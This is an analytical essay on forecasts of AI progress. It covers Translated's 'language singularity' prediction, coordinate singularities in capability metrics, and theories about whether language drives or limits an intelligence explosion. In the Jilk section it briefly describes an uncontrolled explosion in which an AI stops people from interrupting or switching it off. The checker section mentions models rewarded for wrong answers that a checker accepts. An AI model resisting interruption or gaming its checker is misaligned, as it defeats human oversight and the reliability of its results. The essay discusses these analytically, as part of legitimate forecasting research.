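In November 2024, Translated launched a new translation model, Lara, and brought its forecast forward. Translated's *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024) predicted that the company would reach "language singularity" in 2025. Trombetti promised the same to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, including a speed of one second per word. The old trend line gives about 1.4 seconds per word for 2025, so he was predicting faster progress than the trend.

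It apparently didn't. In November 2025, Translated (2025) described its newest model as "approaching single-pass human translation quality", and limited that claim to user-generated content in the most widely spoken languages. A month later, Translated's *Translation and the Limits of Today's AI* (2025) argued that translation exposes structural limits in modern AI designs.

The company had also changed its measure. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* charts progress towards language singularity in errors per thousand words, using chats, reviews and product descriptions. Trombetti told Il Sole 24 Ore that Lara's error rate had fallen from 11 to 2.5 in a year, below the 4.6 of an average translator but above the 1 of a perfect one. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2022, when the company put machine translation at about 50 errors per thousand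 words, and at about 10 after a top translator had corrected it. An average translator can hardly make half as many errors as a top one leaves behind, so the two sets of figures must come from different texts or standards.

By July 2026, the company was using a third measure, the share of translations that professional reviewers approve without knowing which system produced them. Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) reports that the new model beat its rivals in these tests, but it gives no Time to Edit figure and doesn't claim that the singularity has arrived. The company still recommends Time to Edit to its customers, but it doesn't seem to have published a new average in seconds per word since the one for 2022, so outsiders can't tell whether the trend held. The forecast for 2025 seems to have failed, and the original one, for about 2028, isn't due yet.

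### What parity in translation would show

Translated argues that translation is a guide to AI in general because translating well requires an accurate model of the world. The company says many AI researchers believe that solving translation is the closest thing to producing artificial general intelligence. Translation has also been an early testing ground for new methods. TNW notes that researchers applied the Transformer to translation before OpenAI used it in its GPT models. The gap was about one year, not the "many years" stated in the article.

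The company's own results are now the best evidence against this argument. In the company's blind tests, Lara 3 narrowly beat two leading general-purpose models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a public translation benchmark. It was also 23 times as fast as Fable 5 and cost about a quarter as much. If a specialised translation model can beat systems that also write software and help with research, skill at translation is weak evidence of those other abilities.

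An intelligence explosion also needs a feedback loop, and better translations don't help anyone design the next AI model much faster. Translated's *Lara 3 Overview* (2026) describes the nearest thing to a loop in translation, a "data flywheel" in which translators' corrections improve the machine's later suggestions. But people supply the corrections, and they have fewer to make as the machine gets better.

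Trombetti told TNW that machines had already reached this point in some domains and a few languages, and might never reach it for some rare ones. Reaching it one language at a time is a series of ordinary improvements rather than a singularity. But the company's headline about "singularity in AI" suggested something bigger, and PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence* took it to mean that the technological singularity would probably follow once machines could translate as well as people. The later term, "language singularity", is more accurate.

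Translated also has a commercial interest in the idea. It sells machine and human translation, and Translated (2022) predicted that the singularity would increase demand for machine translation 100-fold and for human translation tenfold. That interest doesn't make the timings wrong, but the company chose the filters, drew the trend line and named the end point. Its 2026 overview sensibly advises buyers to ask what a vendor has a commercial incentive to say, and to treat the overview's own comparisons the same way.

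### Drawing a line through the data

Translated was surprised that the trend was so straight. Its explanation is that each step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources than the last, but progress stays steady because computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency have also been growing exponentially. Translated's own plans are consistent with this. The first Lara took 1.2 million GPU hours, and the company's *The Power of Languages* announced a plan to use 20 million in 2025.

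Logrus Global's *The path to signularity is not linear*, from another company in the translation business, objects that the rising cost must make the line flatten. As evidence, it compares two fine-tuned models. The larger one had about 600 times as many parameters but scored only 0.60 on an automatic test, compared with 0.49 for the smaller one. This doesn't refute Translated, which had already accepted that costs rise exponentially. The two companies disagree about whether resources will keep growing fast enough to compensate. Logrus Global's better point is that many different curves fit data like these, but such data can't support its further claim that the true curve is certainly slowing down.

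The published averages alone show how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. The average fell from 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds in 2022, or about 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, it would reach 1 second around 2027. The table compares this projection with those from three other simple rules that also fit both averages exactly.

| What stays constant | Seconds per word in 2026 | Reaches 1 second |
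|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in seconds per word | 1.14 | Around 2027 |
| Yearly percentage fall in seconds per word | 1.45 | Around 2031 |
| Yearly rise in words per second | 1.61 | Around 2038 |
| Yearly percentage fall in the time above 1 second | 1.59 | Never |

Translated has more data than these two averages, and it reports a straight line in seconds, which favours the first row. But halfway between 2015 and 2022, the four curves are all within about 0.2 seconds of each other. A gradual change in the kinds of text or in the translators could hide a difference that small. By 2026, the first curve is at least 0.3 seconds below all the others, so one new average from the company would be a useful test.

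### Infinity from a change of units

If the straight line continues past 1 second, it reaches zero in 2031. Translated's *Time to Edit (TTE)* describes the singularity in translation as the point where Time to Edit approaches zero. It can't get that low while anyone still checks the translations, because checking takes time. The same figures look very different when expressed in words per second.

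| Year | Seconds per word | Words per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 2027 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| 2029 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2030 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 2031 | 0.07 | 14 |
| Four months later | 0 | Infinite |

The middle column falls at a constant rate. The right-hand column is a hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2, the same curve that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population. On this trend, translators would stop spending any time on checking in 2031, which someone who saw only the right-hand column might mistake for a mathematical singularity in translation.

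In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls this kind of illusion a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from how something is measured rather than from the thing itself. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that a different choice of coordinates would remove it, whereas the singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

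Ord's main example is reliability. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails once in every 10 tasks on average. At 100% it never fails, so the average number of tasks per failure is infinite. If accuracy rises from 90% by one percentage point a year, this average reaches 50 after eight years, 100 after nine and infinity after ten. Few real systems become perfectly reliable, but one that does is not paradoxical.

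METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, behaves similarly. Suppose mistakes occur at random and any mistake ruins the task. A system that averages one mistake per ten hours' worth of human work then has a time horizon of about seven hours. Halving the mistake rate doubles the horizon, and reducing it to zero makes the horizon infinite.

According to Ord, an infinite time horizon would only mean that a system could perfectly do the kinds of task in METR's test, however long they were. It might still be poor at learning from a few examples, learning continually or creative work. Another system could be far more capable even at the same kinds of task, by solving harder problems or using much less computing power. The time horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can do, not how fast it works, so an infinite one needn't make the next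 AI system arrive any sooner.

### Which conclusions survive a change of measure

Elo ratings show a milder version of the problem, because a steady rise in Elo corresponds to an exponential rise in the odds of winning. If a chess program gains 100 points a year, its odds of beating the same opponent grow by 78% a year.

However, Elo and the odds of winning can only become infinite together. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too, so a singularity in one appears in the other on the same date. Accuracy and the number of tasks between failures aren't similar, because accuracy stops at 100%. Seconds per word and words per second aren't similar either.

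Super-exponential growth depends more on the choice of scale. If a quantity grows as e^(t²), its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but the percentage growth rate of its logarithm, t², keeps falling. Two people could measure the same AI systems on these two scales and disagree about whether progress was faster than exponential, without either being wrong. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before has this weakness, because the figure depends on how the capabilities index spaces its points. If each point became easier to gain as scores rose, the index would show an acceleration even if nothing else had changed.

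A consistent change of scale does not alter the order of the systems or the date on which one of them passes a fixed mark. If machine translation reaches 1 second per word in 2027, it reaches 1 word per second on the same day. Human parity is therefore a sounder milestone than a rate of growth. A forecast of the date is less robust, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. This is why the first and third rows of the table of forecasts are 11 years apart.

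Ord's distinction also applies to models of a software intelligence explosion, in which the quantity that might become infinite is usually the efficiency of AI algorithms. Infinite efficiency would be equivalent to unlimited computing power, which would solve a great many problems. But Ord points out that performance might still level off on tasks whose answers a computer can't check. AI could then remain worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work even as its efficiency went to infinity.

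## Whether language can drive or limit an intelligence explosion

Time to Edit uses language to measure AI progress. Other writers think language could itself drive or limit an intelligence explosion. Some argue that machines can't keep improving themselves without it, because people store most of what they know in words and use words to build on each other's work. Others expect language to limit self-improvement, because a system that learns mainly from text may not get far beyond what people have already written.

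### Language as a requirement

I. J. Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would have to be very good at ordinary language, so that people could teach it quickly and it could later teach them. He was right about teaching, since people now train and direct AI systems largely through text. He also guessed that natural languages, or something closer to them than to formal languages, were very possibly "an essential ingredient of scientific imagination".

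In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, Jilk (2017) considers an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which each AI system builds a better one without human help and can stop people from interrupting. He argues that both abilities require a "conceptual-linguistic faculty" that works much like the human one.

This faculty links words to the blurry, overlapping impressions that experience leaves, and the links run both ways. Someone who walks past a bank may think of the word "bank", then of money, then of a mortgage payment, while the word alone can bring back the echo in a marble lobby. People use these links to imagine an action's effects before taking it.

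An AI without language could not use human knowledge, most of which exists outside people's heads as words and diagrams. Even with every equation in physics, it would have to connect the word "light" with lightning, fire and the instruments that measure light's speed. If it could not, it would have to rediscover much of science for itself, which took people about 100,000 years. It would probably be faster than people were, but not fast enough for an intelligence explosion. It would also be bad at predicting how people might try to switch it off.

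One objection is that an AI could improve its own software without knowing anything about the outside world. Jilk replies that such a system would have no worrying effects outside its computers and could not get more computers. That reply looks weak now that companies sell access to each improved model and buy more chips to run it. An intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense also doesn't have to be uncontrolled. A company might want one, so the AI wouldn't need to resist interruption. These points don't refute the more modest claim that AI can't take over AI research until it can use what people already know.

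Jilk concluded that the appearance of this faculty would be a warning that superintelligence might be close, although the AI would also need a drive to improve itself. He proposed looking for it using both behavioural tests and inspection of the system's internal workings, and judged in 2017 that no AI had it. Today's leading models read research papers, connect words with images and turn written instructions into working programs. If these abilities amount to the faculty, it appeared some time ago, and its appearance can't be used to predict when an explosion will start. If they don't, then Claude came to lead about a quarter of model-development work at Anthropic without the faculty, so it looks less necessary than Jilk thought.

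His argument also implies a possible limit on an intelligence explosion. An AI that understood human concepts would have a concept of itself, and might worry about its successors much as people worry about AI. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any general method for proving what an arbitrary program will do. The AI therefore couldn't always prove that an improved version would keep its goals, and it might hesitate to build one. That hesitation would be one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters, but it might not last long, because people have the same worry about AI and competition pushes them to build it anyway.

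### A society of minds

Language may matter more for its effect on groups than on individuals. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence didn't come from better individual brains. Language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions do things that none of their members fully understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without knowing what the system did for the economy as a whole.

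Evans and colleagues conclude from this history that the usual picture of one enormous mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong". They expect intelligence to grow as a city does, with billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents that could copy themselves, divide up a problem and recombine the results. They therefore want people to put as much effort into designing institutions for agents as into the agents themselves, with separate AI systems checking one another as courts check governments.

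The history of human language is a poor guide to how fast an intelligence explosion would be. People had language for tens of thousands of years before farming, and Hanson estimates that economic output barely grew during that time. Language may have been necessary for everything that followed, but it didn't produce rapid growth by itself.

A society of agents doesn't rule out the standard models either. Those models already describe a population of AI researchers, and a company that ran a million copies of one model would have both a society and a single project. The social view can add a reason to study how much λ, the gain from adding researchers, could rise with better ways of organising agents. Trammell considers this kind of coordinating technology missing from the usual argument.

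### Conversations inside one model

Much of the new evidence for the social view comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas. They gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models and four ordinary language models. Another AI system then searched the models' written working for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer, a change of viewpoint or a disagreement.

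The reasoning models' chains of thought resembled a conversation much more often than those of ordinary models, even after adjusting for length. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint. For the smaller reasoning model, QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points.

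Kim and colleagues also intervened inside a model, because these differences don't show that conversation improves reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a neural network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They picked a feature that is active around expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it in a small version of DeepSeek-R1 while the model played Countdown. In this game, players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

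| Change to the surprise feature | Countdown problems solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Adjusting one feature doubled the success rate, but the gain may have little to do with society. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. With the surprise feature strengthened, the model also checked its results against the target about six more times per problem, so "Oh!" may work mainly as a cue to stop and check. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the gain, but the model includes only habits that the AI judge could count.

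The last set of experiments used reinforcement learning to train small models. The reward depended almost entirely on correct answers, with a little for correct formatting and nothing for conversation. One model's accuracy on Countdown rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 training steps, and questions and disagreements became more common during training. Models first trained on examples written as dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems.

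| Model and training step | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

The dialogue-trained model's lead may not last, since a Qwen model given no preparatory examples eventually caught up with it. Kim and colleagues also point out that these were small models doing simple tasks. Evans and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of leading reasoning models on hard problems. The evidence for the large models is a statistical association, and the interventions all used much smaller models.

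The experiments also leave out the feedback loop, because no model helped to build its successor. In the reinforcement learning runs, the improvement depended on a program outside the conversation that checked whether the arithmetic was right.

### Language models as libraries

If large groups produce new ideas through language, a mixed society of people and machines might produce the data that future AI needs. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests that this may have begun on the internet. Human culture keeps generating new material because people compete, cooperate and respond to one another, and language models now add large amounts of their own. This could ease the shortage of training data, but only if the exchange produces better material than people and models put into it.

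Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give a reason to doubt that language can drive an intelligence explosion. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. A language model condenses a vast amount of text into something people can query and rearrange, much as a price condenses vast knowledge about supply and demand into one number. In their view, such a model is not an intelligent agent, and more data and computing power won't make it one.

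Their argument implies a limit on how far language models could drive an intelligence explosion. Cultural technologies spread and reorganise ideas, but someone must first come up with those ideas by acting on the world and revising beliefs that turn out to be wrong. They accepted that some future AI might do this but considered existing systems very far from it. They also expected models to be least accurate on anything rare or entirely new.

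The comparison with print and markets is a good guide to AI's social effects, which can be enormous even if no machine has goals of its own. It is less useful for forecasting what AI can do because, unlike a library, AI agents now experiment by writing programs, running them and changing them when they fail. James Evans co-wrote both this essay and the one on agent societies, which appeared about a year later and says that the intelligence explosion "is already here".

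### Learning from one's own output

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) presents the most mathematical case for a limit. The first version, from January 2026, describes a series of language models, each learning from text produced by the one before. Zenil argued that if the share of fresh human data falls towards zero, the models must lose diversity and drift away from the truth. He concluded that a singularity is not near unless AI also uses symbolic methods, which look for explicit rules or programs behind the data.

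A simple case shows how diversity disappears. Suppose each generation produces N samples, and the next generation learns to reproduce them in exactly the same proportions. Let D be the chance that two random outputs differ. Two outputs of the new model trace back to the same sample with probability 1/N, in which case they must be identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two outputs of the old model. On average, therefore,

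new D = (1 − 1/N) × old D

Diversity halves in about 700 generations with 1,000 samples, but takes about 700 million generations to halve with a billion, so this effect alone doesn't endanger a large model. Rare knowledge is lost much more easily. A fact expected to appear once in N samples has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, in which case the next model can't learn it. Training also introduces errors. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that diversity can disappear quickly in practice, starting with the rarest material.

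Fresh data counteracts this. If a fraction α of the training data is real and there are no sampling errors, each round multiplies the model's distance from reality by 1 − α. The distance still shrinks towards zero if the real share declines towards zero slowly enough. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the distance after n rounds is 1/(n + 1) of the original. With shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it never falls below about 29% of the original. In practice, each round also needs enough samples to keep new errors small.

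Zenil has since revised the paper and no longer claims that every model trained on its own output collapses. A model that copied itself perfectly would stay the same. He now argues that copying can't improve a model, because it adds no information about which outputs are better. He is right, and this counts against the idea that AI could become superintelligent just by training on its own writing, but AI companies don't rely on that process.

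### When something outside checks the answers

Companies already train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes every training example, but the checker adds information by rejecting those with wrong answers, so the theorem about closed loops doesn't apply.

The January version already made an exception for truth "strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment", such as the rules of a game. Zenil argued that the exception was of little use, because no perfect checker exists for language, reasoning or the physical world. But a checker doesn't have to be perfect. The table compares a perfect checker with one that accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones.

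| Attempts that are correct | Correct share of accepted answers, perfect checker | Correct share of accepted answers, imperfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 92% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% |

An imperfect checker helps a great deal on problems that the model can sometimes solve. On very hard problems, most accepted answers are wrong, even if the checker is just as accurate. In practice the checker may become less accurate, because reinforcement learning also rewards the model for producing wrong answers that the checker accepts. The limit therefore depends on how fast checking improves as problems get harder.

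The revised paper includes a small experiment on this, in which a learner had to work out the hidden program that generated a string of bits. When it trained only on its own predictions, it ended with 54% accuracy on new bits, barely better than guessing, and found the exact program in 2% of cases. With randomly chosen checks against the real program, accuracy rose to 99% and the learner found the program in 88% of cases. When it could choose which checks to make, it found every program. All three versions agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency couldn't be used to tell which ones were improving.

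Zenil also makes the symbolic requirement much broader than the title suggests. A neural network that writes programs, tests them and learns from the failures would meet it. AI agents already write and test programs, and companies can train models on the results. If this counts as symbolic model synthesis, the need for it is no longer a reason to think a singularity is far away.

The exception also covers much of a software intelligence explosion, because researchers can measure whether a new training method is more efficient, even if they can't easily check research judgement. A lack of good checks is therefore more likely to slow the spread of AI's abilities to other kinds of work than to stop algorithms from becoming more efficient.

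### Thought without words

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for a different approach in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He wants AI to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what the AI's own actions would change. The AI would learn largely by watching the world. It would predict the features that matter rather than every detail of a video, then plan by trying out actions in the model. LeCun often points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much visual data as the largest language models get from text.

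In talks, he has also argued that errors build up as a language model writes. If each word has a 0.1% chance of sending an answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of staying right, and one of 10,000 words has almost no chance. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the model never recovers from an error. The reasoning models that Kim and colleagues studied often went back and corrected themselves, and a computer can check a long proof line by line.

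LeCun's argument about the physical world is stronger. Text may not teach a robot how to handle a slippery glass. But AI research consists mostly of text, code and mathematics, so a system with a poor grasp of physical objects might still automate much of it. If LeCun is right, this weakness would mainly slow the feedback loops that depend on robots and new chip factories.

Neuroscience gives another reason not to equate language with intelligence. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that people use language mainly to communicate, not to think. Some people speak fluently but reason badly. Others who have lost nearly all their language after brain damage can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and understand what other people are thinking. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that process language respond little to such tasks.

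This is evidence against Good's guess that scientific imagination needs natural language. It also means that fluency alone doesn't prove a machine can think. A machine trained on language might still be able to think, because a network might develop other ways of reasoning to predict text well. Fedorenko and her co-authors regard language as a powerful means of passing knowledge between generations, so their findings fit the social account of human progress quite well.

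### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics offers a direct test of the claim that language models can't go beyond what people have written. In January, Zenil argued that current generative AI could only rearrange its training data and could not produce "truly novel concepts, laws, or truths". Several mathematical discoveries involving language models followed within the year.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to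 verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In November, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared the same month.

These results refute the January claim about new truths. If a theorem isn't new because it was always implicit in the axioms, then all human mathematics is derivative too. Zenil himself gave 7 + 5 = 12 as an example of knowledge that goes beyond its starting concepts, because somebody has to do the calculation. The revised paper no longer says that a neural network can't produce a new proposition.

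The discoveries show how far AI can get where reliable tests exist. They are weaker evidence about fields such as medicine, where a test may take years. They don't refute the theorem about closed loops, since mathematicians or proof checkers could test every answer. They also don't show a feedback loop, because a theorem about points in a plane doesn't make the next model cheaper to train.

One of them also supports Jilk's point about the value of the human literature. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a theory of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The outside experts who accepted the proof complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on.

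### What the language theories add to forecasts

None of these theories gives a date. Some do suggest things to measure that the standard models leave out.

| Theory | Speed | Ceiling | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explosion requires human-like concepts and words | Slower if AI hesitates to build successors | None | AI can use human knowledge unaided, which has arguably happened |
| Intelligence grows through societies of agents | Depends on how well agents work together | None | Ever larger teams of agents keep producing more |
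| Language models only reorganise human knowledge | None | Existing human ideas, which AI has already passed in mathematics | None |
| Models can't improve by copying themselves | None | The model's starting ability, unless something outside checks its work | AI makes progress in fields where checking used to be slow or unreliable |
| Intelligence requires a world model | Slower progress in physical work | Tasks that text can't teach | Robots learn unfamiliar tasks quickly |

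The fourth theory is the most useful for forecasting because researchers could measure what share of AI research tasks have results that can be checked within a day, and how often those checks are wrong. An estimate of r based on past research doesn't show whether AI will keep improving once it reaches the tasks that are hardest to check.

Evans and colleagues think the social view clarifies the policy question, because people who expect one all-powerful machine may spend their effort preventing something that never arrives and neglect the rules for billions of ordinary agents. This is a good reason to work on those rules, but a weaker reason to dismiss rapid self-improvement, since a group of agents inside one company could also improve faster than anyone outside could follow.

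In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that talk of a singularity obscures more than it clarifies. They trace the idea to the science fiction of the 1990s and complain that it distracts people from what AI is doing to bureaucracies, markets and democracy. They date the real Singularity to the Industrial Revolution, two centuries ago. That comparison is helpful for thinking about how institutions adapt to a new technology, but not for judging whether the next five years' worth of AI progress will take five years or one.
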